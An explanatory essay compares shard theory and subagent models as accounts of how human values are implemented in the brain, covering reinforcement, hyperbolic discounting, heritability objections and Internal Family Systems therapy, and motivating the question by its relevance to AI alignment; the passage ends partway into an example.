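# Shards and subagents: two models of how human values are implemented

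## The question and the terms it needs

Shard theory and subagent models are two accounts of how the brain implements human values. Both require a broad definition of a value as an influence on a person's decisions that steers them towards something, such as old friends, or away from something, such as heights. In shard theory, values are simple learned circuits that situations activate. In subagent models, they are parts of the mind with their own goals, which vote, bid or bargain over what the person does. Much of the recent writing on both comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

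Suppose that someone walking home passes a bakery, smells fresh donuts, wants one, slows down, and then walks on.

On the circuit account, the smell and the sight of the window activate neural connections that earlier donuts strengthened, and this activity pushes the person towards the door. The person may also catch their reflection in the glass or remember a doctor's remark, which activates circuits that developed from different occasions and push the other way. In this case the second push is stronger, so the person keeps walking. Around the corner the smell is gone, the donut circuits become inactive, and the person no longer wants a donut.

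On the subagent account, one part of the person wants sweetness and another wants health. They disagree about the bakery, and this evening the part that wants health wins. The part that wants sweetness keeps its goal after losing. It may argue for something sweet again in the supermarket an hour later, or come up with a good reason to take the same route home tomorrow.

In both accounts the person slows down and walks on, so a passer-by could not tell which is right. If the accounts differ, they differ over what happens in the brain and what the person does elsewhere. Even there the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because context in shard theory means all the inputs that reach a circuit, including thoughts as well as the outside situation. Someone who remembers the bakery while sitting at a desk can activate the donut circuits with no donut nearby.

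Both accounts borrow vocabulary from machine learning. Reward is a signal that strengthens the computations that led to it. When the person first bit into a donut, the taste of sugar set off this signal, and the thoughts and movements that had brought the donut to the mouth became a little more likely to recur in similar circumstances. Reward in this sense is neither the donut nor the pleasure of eating it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie uses the word in much the same way. In a review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures (2002) explains that reward, for Ainslie, is whatever makes the behaviour before it more probable, so it can differ from pleasure.

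In reinforcement learning, a system acts, sometimes receives reward, and shifts its later behaviour towards the actions that were followed by reward. The person at the bakery has learned this way from years of donuts, some stomach aches, and perhaps a parent's praise for choosing the apple.

A circuit is a group of connected neurons, or of units in an artificial network, that performs one computation. One circuit may detect the smell of frying dough, and another may turn that detection into a push towards the bakery door. Writers on both sides use the word "bid" for a push towards or against an action or plan. A shard is the set of computations that are activated in particular contexts and that grew from similar past reinforcement events. The person's history with donuts would therefore have left a donut shard, or a broader one for sweets.

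The world model is the learned representation that a brain uses to predict what will happen. The walker's world model includes what is behind the bakery door, what a donut costs and how sluggish they will feel at nine o'clock. The planner is the process that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results. Here the options are to go in, walk on, or walk on and eat an apple at home. Prediction and comparison do not yet supply a preference, since a brain could predict perfectly that opening the door leads to a donut and still have no inclination to go in or walk on.

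A subagent is a part of a mind that can usefully be described as having its own goal and acting to reach it. Sotala, who has written a long series of essays on the idea, says that people express it in everyday speech when they say that one part of them wants X while another part wants Y. He adds that the parts may also be less active, as different sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. On this reading, the person outside the bakery is a single chooser who thinks at one moment of how comforting donuts are and at the next of how heavy they feel in the stomach.

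### The single-agent picture

Both accounts are alternatives to an older and simpler picture, in which a person is one agent with one ranking of all outcomes. A utility function expresses this ranking by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent does not know what will follow from an action, it weights the number for each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest average, or expected utility. Suppose walking on is worth 6 to the person outside the bakery, while a donut is worth 8 if it leaves their appetite for dinner intact and 2 if it spoils it, and the chances are even. Going in then has an expected utility of 5, so the person walks on. There is no conflict in this version, because the pull towards the door is just one term in the sum.

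The picture gets its standing from a family of mathematical results called the coherence theorems. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) summarises their typical conclusion as being that a system's behaviour either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. The simplest example is circular preferences. Suppose someone has a donut, and prefers a donut to a bun, a bun to an apple and an apple to a donut. If they pay a penny each time they swap for something they prefer, after three swaps they will have the original donut back and be three pennies poorer. No assignment of numbers to the three foods can represent these preferences, and avoiding such circles is a step towards having a utility function. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales sets out the version of this argument that matters most in alignment, which leads to the prediction that artificial systems able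 to do all kinds of cognitive work at a high level would behave as if they maximised expected utility.

The picture of a person as having a single ranking of preferences works better than its critics sometimes allow. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala points out that much incoherent behaviour survives only because nobody has noticed it. Someone who is told that they do their chores in a wasteful order will probably change the order. Psychologists get inconsistent answers when they put different wordings of one question to different groups, but the effect weakens when the same people see both wordings, because many of them notice the inconsistency and correct it. A single ranking is a poor fit for the behaviour of someone who sees the problem clearly and carries on anyway.

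In his favourite demonstration, Ainslie asks a room of people to choose between a cheque for 100 dollars that they can cash now and one for 200 dollars that they can cash in three years. More than half usually take the 100. He then offers 100 dollars in six years or 200 dollars in nine, and virtually everyone takes the 200, although the only change is that both delays are six years longer.

An agent that discounts the future at a constant rate cannot reverse its preference in this way. If a sum loses a quarter of its present value with each year of delay, 200 dollars in three years is worth about 84 dollars now, which is less than 100. Adding six years to both delays shrinks both values by the same factor, to about 15 and 18, so the smaller, earlier sum is still worth more. Ainslie proposes a hyperbolic curve instead, on which value falls steeply at short delays and slowly at long ones. In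 its usual form, the present value of an amount *A* after a delay *D* is *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is set to 1 per year for easy arithmetic, the smaller sum is worth more at the short delays, by 100 to 50, but the larger sum is worth more once six years are added, by about 20 to 14. A show of hands about hypothetical cheques is weak evidence on its own, but according to Scott-Kakures, Ainslie also draws on animal studies, experiments with human subjects and clinical observation.

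The same curve fits the bakery example. At breakfast both the donut and a comfortable evening are hours away, and the evening is worth more. At the bakery window the donut is only thirty seconds away, and it is now worth more than the evening. Scott-Kakures takes a more serious case from the journals of the novelist John Cheever, which follows the same pattern. Cheever wakes at three in the morning disgusted with drink, yet reaches for the whiskey every noon.

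It is doubtful that the curve accounts for all of this. Scott-Kakures objects that it describes a person who prefers one thing in the morning and another at noon, while the classic puzzle of akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment) is about someone who judges, even with the bottle in hand, that it would be better not to drink. A shift in preference at noon doesn't explain that simultaneous judgment. He also wonders whether discounting explains akrasia or only represents it. Both doubts leave room for a theory in which several influences act at the same time.

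They do not show that such a theory must have parts with separate goals. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie writes that the bargaining he describes does not require brain centres to have incompatible goals. The parties are the same person at different times. The walker could use all the same brain circuits at breakfast and at the window and still have conflicting preferences, because the donut is at a different distance. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012), Ainslie also notes that people experience themselves as basically unitary, even though they have lasting conflicts of motivation that conventional utility theory cannot explain. A model that divides the mind into competing parts must also explain this experience of unity.

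A defender of the single ranking can answer all these cases by describing the outcomes more finely. "A donut" may have no fixed place in the ranking, but "a donut at half past five, with the smell in the air, after a bad day" can have one, and so can "whiskey at noon". Suitable numbers will then always exist, but the table of numbers needs an entry for every circumstance, and an observer can fill in an entry only after seeing what the person does there. Predicting the next choice requires knowing what produces the entries, which shard theory and subagent models try to explain. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence introduction*, makes this point by calling the person as a single goal-directed agent a "leaky abstraction", a programming term for a simplification that works well until the details it hides start to affect the result.

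### Where the two models come from

The idea of a mind made of parts is much older than either model. Its best-known computational version is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had tried to get a robot to stack children's blocks and found that no single method ever worked well by itself, according to a passage quoted in *Examining the Society of Mind*. Ainslie came to a similar idea through clinical work. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he described the will as a bargain among a person's successive selves, each tempted to make an exception just this once. The alignment community took up the subject in 2019. In January, Sotala began his sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind, which draws on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation. Later that year, John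 Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that an agent whose preferences have gaps can behave like a committee whose members must all agree. In 2023, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he withdrew the claim that such gaps need not leave the agent worse off. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published the main statement of shard theory in September 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, describes shards as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. One example is the pull towards a friend who is nearby.

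The word "agent" has different meanings in this lineage. In the book's *Prologue*, Minsky applies it to processes that are individually mindless. When someone drinks tea, grasping agents keep hold of the cup and balancing agents keep the tea from spilling, each without any knowledge of what the others are doing. These agents are very close to circuits. In *Conflict*, a later chapter, agents such as Builder and Wrecker disagree about whether a tower of blocks is tall enough to knock down. If their quarrel continues, it weakens Play, the agent above them, until Eat or Sleep can take control of the child. This sounds like rivalry between parts with goals, though Minsky has added no new kind of component. Sotala similarly calls the neural pattern behind a habit a subagent, and says that he is simplifying drastically. One writer can therefore call a part of the brain a circuit and another can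 call it a subagent without disagreeing about what is in it.

### Why alignment researchers care

One reason is that people often describe the aim of alignment as giving an AI human values, and what that means depends on what human values are. Consider a program that orders groceries for the person in the example, after observing them pass the bakery twenty times and go in three times. If the person has one utility function, the program's job is to estimate it, and the three visits are either noise or a sign that some circumstance matters. If the wanting belongs to circuits that the smell activates, the person may not want donuts at home, and a box of them on the kitchen counter would create the desire it was meant to satisfy. If a part of the person wants sweetness all day and usually loses, the program has to decide whether that part deserves to win occasionally, and whether to copy the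 person's parts, the way those parts settle disputes, or only the results.

Wentworth imagines a future AI that reads a complete scan of a human brain and calculates the preferences in it. He asks whether it would find a single optimiser with one utility function or several optimisers that negotiate with one another. He thinks neither picture is probably complete, but he would bet that the second is much closer to the truth. Nobody can run that test yet. Shard theorists would add a third possible finding, that the brain contains many circuits that influence decisions but few that optimise anything.

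The other reason concerns how AI systems acquire values of their own, if they do. Developers train many such systems partly by reinforcement, and shard theory began with the idea that a human lifetime is a similar kind of training run. AXRP (2023), an interview podcast on alignment research, introduced Pope's theory as a perspective focused on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory*, an overview from a training programme for alignment researchers, presents it as a research programme on how reinforcement schedules relate to the values a learner ends up with, and makes predictions about both AI systems and humans.

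In the donut example, years of reward left the person wanting donuts, and hardly anyone who stops at a bakery is seeking the reward signal in their own brain. If artificial networks learn in the same way, a system that developers reward for helpful answers might come to pursue particular kinds of help in particular contexts, and might never adopt reward itself as its goal. This inference depends on how similar brains and networks are, and they differ in structure, in what they learn from, and in who decides what earns a reward. Wentworth's 2019 argument does not depend on that similarity, because he meant it to cover any system that selection pressure keeps from wasting resources. His main example was a financial market.

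## Shard theory: values as circuits activated by situations

A newborn has no concept of juice, friendship or money, but will probably grow up to care about all three. To explain how, Pope and Turner's 2022 essay proposes that genes build a few simple reward circuits, that these circuits strengthen whatever thoughts and actions preceded a reward, and that a person's values are the accumulated result of this strengthening.

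### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out locally random. Genes determine its large-scale layout, including which regions connect to which, but chance and learning determine most connections between individual neurons. Pope and Turner also assume that the brain does self-supervised learning: it constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. This needs no teacher, because each prediction can be checked against what comes next. A child acquires a world model this way. Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning, with genetically specified reward circuits in the brainstem and midbrain.

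The word "locally" matters because genes can prepare a patch of cortex to learn a certain kind of pattern without containing the pattern. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI whose work influenced this assumption, compares the newborn cortex to an untrained image-recognition network. The designer has already decided which layer feeds into which and that neighbouring pixels are processed together, but the network can't recognise anything until it has been trained on some images.

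Pope and Turner infer from this that the genome cannot directly specify values about learned concepts. To install a fear of death directly, for example, genes would have to connect a fear circuit to the neurons that represent death. But neurons come to represent death only through learning, and which ones do probably differs from person to person. A small child has no concept of death yet, so none of its neurons represent it. Pope and Turner compare the problem to searching a trained artificial network for its concept of a tree. The network contains the concept, but nobody could have predicted its location before training.

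Genes can, however, attach reward to signals with a fixed location, such as those from the taste buds. Learning might then extend the effects of such wiring, as in Byrnes's analysis of disgust. He thinks that the grimace and the accompanying feeling are inborn, but that people learn the concept of disgust, which varies between cultures, and most of what triggers the reaction. The idea of licking one's own armpit can therefore provoke a grimace without any gene that specifies armpits as a trigger.

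This argument from difficulty is not a proof. Byrnes points out that humans have roughly 25,000 genes and perhaps 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), so the genome cannot list every connection. But a short program can generate a long, intricate output, so the count alone does not show that values are learned. Byrnes also allows that people could inherit a disposition to fear death specifically, as long as it worked through learning. The argument excludes a direct connection from the genes to a learned concept, but it doesn't limit how strongly genes can influence what a person learns.

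Pope and Turner admit that they can't yet explain how the reward system produces penalties in some ordinary cases. For example, someone who sends a drunken text and feels embarrassed about it the next morning seems to receive such a penalty, even though no gene can detect an embarrassing text message.

### How a baby comes to want juice

Pope and Turner's main example avoids this difficulty by starting from a reward that genes could plausibly specify. They suppose a baby has a circuit that produces reward when her taste buds detect sugar while she is hungry. They present what follows as a speculative story about how one simple value might form.

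At first the baby has hardly any world model. She grabs a pouch of apple juice within reach, sips from it and tastes sugar. The reward strengthens the connections that were active just before, which gives her a reflex to reach for a pouch when it is in the middle of her visual field. If the pouch is behind her, nothing happens, because she has no representation of things she cannot see.

Meanwhile, she has been learning a rough model of the room through prediction. One day this model represents a pouch behind her, and she happens to turn round. The sight of the pouch triggers the old reflex, and she drinks. The reward strengthens the reaching, and also her tendency to turn when her world model represents juice behind her. After many such episodes, rules that once depended on a pattern in her visual field also respond to concepts such as "juice" and "behind me". Pope and Turner call these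 rules contextual heuristics.

The baby next develops a crude planner. She has already learned what her movements do, because she needed this to predict her own sensations. A rule such as "if this movement is likely to bring juice into view, make it" uses that knowledge and grows stronger because following it leads to reward. On this account, the baby can build a planner from abilities she gained by learning to predict, so she does not need an inborn one.

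By this time she has other heuristics, including some that draw her towards friendly adults. If she turns to the juice, then to the adult, then back to the juice, she may get neither. Reward therefore reinforces whatever makes her settle on one course. Pope and Turner describe this settling as a kind of bidding. When the juice circuits are active, they fire in ways that have made juice-getting plans more likely in the past.

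Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who set out the theory's main claims in December 2022, gives an example of such a bid. If a memory of drinking juice has often led the planner to choose juice, reward will have strengthened the habit of bringing up that memory at opportune moments. Reward has not strengthened a tactic that the baby has never tried, however well it would work. On this account, a bid is a learned habit of influencing the planner, and the circuit needs no strategy to make one.

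### Why the shard favours juice over reward

The baby could in principle have learned to want the reward signal, since reward strengthened her circuits. Pope and Turner use credit assignment, the process that determines which computations a reward strengthens, to explain why she doesn't. In an example from the CHAI summary, a friend's smile activates a person's reward centre. Credit goes to the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke, and the person becomes more inclined to have similar thoughts in future.

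The computations that led the baby to the sugar involved the concept of juice. None of them referred to her sugar-reward circuit, because she has no concept of it. Reward strengthens only the computations that took part, so the strengthened circuits make her more likely to choose plans that she predicts, using her world model, will end in juice.

Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people do not want to wirehead, which means stimulating their own reward circuits directly. Suppose the baby is now an adult who knows some neuroscience. She correctly predicts that an electrode in the right place would produce more reward than any drink, and that once she has it she will lose interest in juice. Her juice circuits respond to predicted juice, so they bias her against having the electrode implanted. The circuits that formed around her friends do the same, since she would see her friends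 less.

Many people who have never taken cocaine know that it would produce intense reward but feel no pull towards it, while some who have taken it want it badly. Credit assignment would explain this difference, because the first dose strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. But a far-sighted person who cared only about total lifetime reward might also avoid cocaine for fear of addiction, so the example does not distinguish between the two accounts.

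The explanation's reliance on timing is a weaker point. The baby's juice heuristics form before she has any concept of her own pleasure, but older children and adults often think "this will feel good" before they eat a slice of cake. That thought precedes the reward and can receive credit for it like any other thought. Shard theorists accept this. As Chan describes their position, some shards may steer towards particular sensations, while most attach to things in the world model. A committed pleasure-seeker therefore doesn't refute the theory. The disagreement is about what proportion of shards steer towards sensations, and Pope and Turner offer no way to measure it.

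### What counts as a shard

Pope and Turner count computations as part of the same shard if they grew from similar past reinforcement events. A subshard is a part of a shard that certain contexts activate. For example, the subshards of the baby's juice shard include the rule for reaching towards a visible pouch, the rule for turning towards one behind her, and the habits that influence her planner. Turner suggested the name "shard" and liked the comparison with crystals, which grow and look different from different sides.

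This definition excludes anything that did not develop through reinforcement. An inborn sucking reflex is not a shard, even though it responds to context and affects what the baby does. The knowledge that juice is wet is not a shard either, since it belongs to the world model. Pope and Turner also say that shards are not full subagents.

Some readers objected that philosophers would call these things desires rather than values, since a person can judge that giving to charity is good without ever feeling moved to give. One of the essay's authors replied that a judgment that never moves anyone to act is not a value in the sense that matters for alignment, because an AI that professed to care about human flourishing but did nothing to promote it would be a failure. He added that the essay addressed only simple values and that an account of abstract ones would have to come later. The juice example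 therefore supports conclusions about simple desires more directly than conclusions about abstract values such as justice.

The theory's account of how shards influence the planner also has a large gap. Chan notes that it does not specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. Suppose the juice shard bids for the pouch with a strength of 2, and another shard bids for a nearby adult with a strength of 1. If the strongest bid always wins, the baby goes for the juice every time. Chan uses a different rule in a toy example, in which the chance of following a shard is proportional to *e* raised to the strength of its bid. Under that rule, the baby goes for the juice about 73 per cent of the time and for the adult about 27 per cent. How predictable the baby is thus depends on the rule, and Pope and Turner don't choose between these two or propose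 another.

### The theory applied to its authors' own cases

Pope and Turner apply the theory to a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone who passes a pond and sees a child drowning will probably wade in, even if it ruins an expensive pair of shoes. Few people give the same amount to save a child far away. Pope and Turner attribute this difference to past rewards. Most of the times a person was rewarded for helping a child, they were face to face, perhaps with a smile at the end. The circuits that grew from those experiences respond strongly to seeing a child in danger, and weakly to knowing that a child somewhere is in danger. Pope and Turner explain obedience in Stanley Milgram's experiments similarly.

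This explanation is plausible, but the behaviour was well known before shard theory, and there are other explanations. One is that the passer-by can be sure that wading in will help, while a donor has to trust a charity. Another is that natural selection might have favoured people who helped neighbours who could help them in return. A researcher could test these explanations by varying how vivid the distant child is while keeping the donor's certainty about helping fixed. Shard theory implies that a photograph or a video call should then increase giving. It also implies, more distinctively, that the increase should depend on the donor's own history with children, though this is much harder to check.

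Pope and Turner's money example shows the same reversal as Ainslie's cheques. People tend to prefer 500 dollars today to 505 tomorrow, but 505 dollars in 366 days to 500 in 365. Pope and Turner suggest that money available today activates shards that grew from immediate rewards, but a payment a year away barely activates them. Shards concerned with longer-term planning then have more influence on the choice and steer it towards the larger sum.

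Ainslie's hyperbolic curve makes a more precise prediction about the same choice. If a person's impatience *k* is 0.02 per day, 505 dollars tomorrow is worth about 495 today, so the person takes the 500 today. If both payments are delayed by *D* days, the larger sum becomes the better one once *D* exceeds 100 − 1/*k*, which here is 50 days. Shard theory does not predict when this switch happens, because it has no measure of how a shard's activation falls with delay. But it suggests an experiment that the curve alone does not. If a stack of banknotes on the table activates the short-term shards, its presence should change the choice even when the delays stay the same.

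Pope and Turner explain several other quirks in the same way. A shopper who wants to avoid sweets may take a longer route round the supermarket to stay out of the sweets aisle. An agent with a single fixed ranking wouldn't need to, since it could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. The detour makes sense if the sight of sweets activates a sweets shard.

When people choose a snack for a future meal, their current hunger affects whether they pick fruit or a chocolate bar. Pope and Turner think that many of them know what they will crave later, but that the shards active now have more influence over the choice. A common alternative explanation is that people wrongly expect their present appetite to last. A researcher could compare the two explanations by asking people to predict their later cravings as well as choose a snack. If the predictions were accurate but the choices still followed present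 hunger, that would favour the shard explanation.

Pope and Turner also apply the theory to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with a bad project because of what they have already invested in it. The shards active during a project tend to be the ones that support it, so they influence the person to continue. Pope and Turner mention an experiment with pigeons that does not seem to fit this explanation, but they think no single theory will explain every result in such a large and varied literature.

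To show that the theory cannot explain just any behavior, they invent the claim that people near tall sunflowers become timid and easier to sell things to. They then look for past reinforcement that could have produced a sunflower-timidity shard, find none, and conclude that the claim is false.

The sunflower example works less well than shard theory's proponents hope. If tall sunflowers did make people more obedient, an explanation would be easy to find. Tall sunflowers loom over people as adults loom over children, and adults reward children for obedience. The theory appears to exclude the effect only because nobody believed in it. Shard theory does exclude a shared learned value with no shared history of reinforcement behind it, but testing this requires independent knowledge of people's histories.

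When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, Turner answered that the best way to refute the theory is through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain does no reinforcement learning. He said that suitable histories could produce many different arrangements of shards, so the theory does not rule out large classes of values. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues that even asking what shard theory predicts is a confusion, because the name covers several related claims that each need separate assessment. On that approach, the hunger explanation could be right even if the sunk cost explanation is wrong. Shard theory's explanations of these cases are therefore mostly after the fact, though some suggest experiments that could count against the theory.

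### The objection from inherited values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks existing evidence counts against shard theory. In October 2022 he argued that Pope and Turner had revived a version of the blank slate, the view that the mind starts out almost empty and gets nearly all its content from experience. He reasoned that if values develop from personal experience and a few reward circuits that everyone shares, differences in values should mostly reflect differences in upbringing and culture.

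Miller's main evidence is about heritability, the share of a trait's variation within one population at one time that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Miller cites a 2015 pooled analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found that the average heritability was 0.49 and that the environment siblings share in the family home typically had a negligible effect. According to Miller, political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and religious commitment, moral intuitions and tastes in food are also heritable.

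Miller also argues that if genes set up the reward circuits before birth and experience does the rest, the influence of genes should fade as people grow up, but it often increases. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found a similar trend for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven. He also cites brain-imaging research that found genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex, which Pope and Turner assume starts out randomly wired.

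Turner replied that the theory is compatible with all of this. Genes can affect which parts of the cortex get insulating myelin without encoding how to recognise a dog or how boldly to flirt. Reward circuits can differ between people and change over a lifetime. He gave mathematical ability as a parallel. It is heritable, but he doubts that evolution hard-coded it, since our ancestors were under little pressure to do mathematics. Genes may instead adjust how well certain regions learn, and those regions may end up handling mathematics. Pope said he had always roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values.

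Byrnes offered an explanation for the trend with age. Suppose a girl's inborn reward circuits would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and never comes across them. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, finds these ideas, and takes to them. Her genes now make a larger difference to what she believes than they did when she was a child.

These replies answer most of Miller's objection. Heritability concerns differences between people, and it doesn't show whether genes built a value directly or built a reward circuit that made the value easy to learn. Miller also takes the claim about the genome to imply that genes could not build a heart or a retina, but Pope and Turner are discussing a different problem, how to connect an inborn circuit to something the brain hasn't learned yet.

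The small effect of the shared family environment is harder for shard theory to explain. Siblings grow up with the same parents and house rules, so they share many reinforcement events. If such events form values, we would expect siblings to resemble each other more than their genes alone would make them. A shard theorist can answer that the same events reward two children differently because their reward circuits differ, and that much of childhood happens outside the home. But this leaves much of the explanation to the reward circuits, and Byrnes says that nobody yet knows what the human reward function is.

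The twin estimates are disputed. In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, argues that twin models count interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability. If he is right, the home may matter more than Miller's figures suggest, which would make the twin evidence less of a problem for shard theory.

Turner thinks part of shard theory, the account of how reward strengthens circuits, could hold even if the cortex is not randomly initialised. But he says that if that assumption were false, he would start to wonder what other complicated mechanisms evolution had found, and would give the account less weight. Miller does not regard his own objection as fatal, and thinks a revised shard theory could take the genetic evidence into account.

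### What is new, and how to find a shard

One critic in the alignment community agreed that most of the theory's claims are true or nearly true, but complained that almost none of the true ones are original. According to the critic, most of those were already in the literature on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a prediction machine, or in earlier models of the mind as many agents. The critic found the newer claims confused, including the one about the genome, and thought the new vocabulary made existing research harder to find.

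The emphasis on context also has precedents in psychology. The 2024 essay *Shard Theory*, by the pseudonymous ErisApprentice, compares it to conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal that has accompanied food or pain. The essay objects that shard theory neglects top-down influences, which could make the learning of values less tied to particular contexts. For example, someone who reads that a favourite brand uses forced labour may stop wanting its shoes in every shop at once, without a bad experience in any of them. Pope and Turner can reply that the memory of the article is part of the context in each shop. That reply is consistent with their definition, but it leaves very few observations that could show the theory to be wrong.

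Shard theory could be unoriginal and still be true. One reader took its resemblance to existing neuroscience models, in which brain regions bid for control of the muscles, as independent confirmation. But the resemblance supports only what the theories have in common. Shard theory adds the claim that values come in units with a shared history of reinforcement, and researchers have to be able to find those units to test it.

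Chan's main complaint is that the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for picking out the shards in a given network. He writes that he did not know how he would identify one in an artificial network or even in himself, and that the theory did not match his own inner experience very well.

The definition is hard to apply, partly because it refers to history. To show that a group of connections in an adult's brain is a juice shard, a researcher would need to know which rewards strengthened those connections decades earlier, and no such record exists. The word "similar" is also vague. If apple juice, orange juice and milk all rewarded the baby, she may have three shards or a single drinks shard with three subshards, and the definition does not determine which. Another formulation from the same debate treats shards as dense regions in a continuous spread of computations.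 That may be closer to how brains work, but it means that shards have no sharp edges and that there may be no exact number of them.

Artificial networks remove one of these obstacles, because a developer can record every reward in training. Chan suggested that shard theorists start with reinforcement-learning agents small enough to trace the computations behind each choice.

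## Subagent models: values as parts with their own goals

Shard theorists start with a newborn's reward circuits and trace how adult values develop from them, whereas Sotala starts with adults who cannot make themselves do what they think best and infers what kind of brain would behave this way. His essay sequence, *Multiagent Models of Mind*, divides the brain into subsystems that communicate partly through a shared workspace. The workspace comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, according to which many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness, and whatever one of them brings into consciousness becomes available to all the others.

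### A robot that avoids catastrophes

*Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (Sotala, 2019) introduces the parts by designing an imaginary robot. The robot learns by reinforcement, so it has to try out actions, and some of them, such as touching a hot stove, could wreck it. It might also forget a narrow escape and repeat the mistake. Sotala therefore gives it a permanent store of the situations that came just before past damage, an idea he takes from machine-learning research. The robot uses this store to train a fear model, which estimates how likely a new situation is to end in catastrophe.

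Protesters against technological unemployment may attack Sotala's robot with flamethrowers, and its fear model learns to respond to the signs they wear. But a fear that starts only when the danger is in view may come too late, so Sotala adds a manager, a subprogram that learns which actions tend to set off the fear and blocks them in advance, for instance by keeping the robot away from the protesters' headquarters. He also adds firefighters, which try to shut the fear down once it has started. Managers and firefighters are both protectors. The default planner proposes whatever it predicts will bring the most reward, but it has only a few votes.

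The parts cannot observe one another and can only send items to the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast. At each step the robot selects one item at random, with a probability proportional to its votes, and it acts on an intention only if it stays in the workspace for several steps in a row. Suppose the intention to make breakfast must stay there for three steps. With 80 per cent of the votes, this takes about five steps on average, and with 40 per cent it takes about 24. Halving the planner's share of the votes therefore makes the robot take about five times as long to act, which would look like procrastination to an onlooker.

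A manager can cause this delay by voting for anything else, so the robot may keep forgetting about breakfast. Another part narrates what the robot has done. It has access to the intentions and actions but doesn't know which parts produced them, so it concludes that there is one, slightly forgetful robot. Sotala uses this to explain Ainslie's observation that people with lasting inner conflicts still feel basically unitary.

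### What the therapy contributes

The names of the robot's parts come from Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed. In IFS, an exile is a part that holds painful memories, often from childhood. Managers arrange the person's life so that nothing triggers the exile, and firefighters dull the pain when something does, perhaps with food or alcohol. In therapy, the client talks to the managers and firefighters, gets their permission to approach the exile, and shows the exile that the old danger has passed. According to IFS, everyone also has a Self, a calm and compassionate core that is not one of the parts.

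Sotala keeps the three roles and most of the method, but changes the explanation. In IFS, the mind hides an exile to spare the person pain. Sotala thinks the brain keeps the memory separate so that the person will never forget the danger, and that the protectors exist to keep the person safe. The protectors often fail because they respond to the fear instead of the danger. A manager that blocks every thought about the protesters prevents fear very well, but it also stops the robot from working out how to avoid them. Sotala does not require the parts to have names or faces, and his own feel more like bodily sensations and fragments of desire.

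He presents all this as an argument that something like IFS could be true, and warns that IFS has conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence. *Internal Family Systems* (Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene, 2024) also calls the evidence base "strikingly small" for a therapy with decades of use. It cites three studies with some support for the therapy's acceptability or effectiveness.

A more recent trial, *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026), compared IFS with a nature-based stress-reduction programme in 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Both groups had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. The IFS patients attended more group sessions and liked them better. Symptoms fell substantially in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Matuschak, in *Internal family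 systems*, quotes the same result from a pilot study that compared IFS with cognitive behavioural therapy in 37 women with depression. Trials this small could easily miss a moderate difference, so they do not show that the treatments work equally well.

Even strong evidence that IFS works would do little to show whether minds contain exiles and managers. In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 patients questionnaires before and after the programme to see what changed, without a control group. The patients became more compassionate towards themselves and better at observing their thoughts from a distance, and those who improved more in these ways tended to see their symptoms ease more. Any therapy that teaches people to be kinder to themselves might have this effect, whether or not it uses the idea of parts.

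Writers on IFS also differ over what a part is. Ally and colleagues describe parts as "self-organizing patterns" that show up in thoughts, feelings and behaviour, which would fit most theories of the mind, including shard theory. *Know Thy Selves* (2017), a study of perspective-taking, describes them as relatively discrete subpersonalities. *When the clinician becomes the manager* (2026), a paper on suicide prevention, leaves the question open because its argument holds even if parts are only a convenient way to organise conflicting motives. It calls the idea of an undamaged Self a "substantive and debatable claim".

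Clients' reports of meeting their parts are weak evidence, because the therapy teaches them what to look for. A reader of *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* suggested that parts come into being when somebody asks about them, like characters in improvised theatre. The training in *Know Thy Selves* drew on a longer list of parts for healthy people, including pleasure parts and caring parts. If people find whichever parts their teacher lists, what they find is little guide to how the brain is organised. The therapy's results therefore give Sotala's model little support, and the case for it has to rest on how well it explains behaviour.

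### How Eric's protectors pile up

The main example in Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* is an imaginary man called Eric. As a child, Eric learns that disagreeing with people is unsafe, and he develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever they ask. This works at home. As an adult, he says yes to so many requests that he has no time for himself, but saying no still feels dangerous. He then develops a new protector that keeps him away from people who might ask for something.

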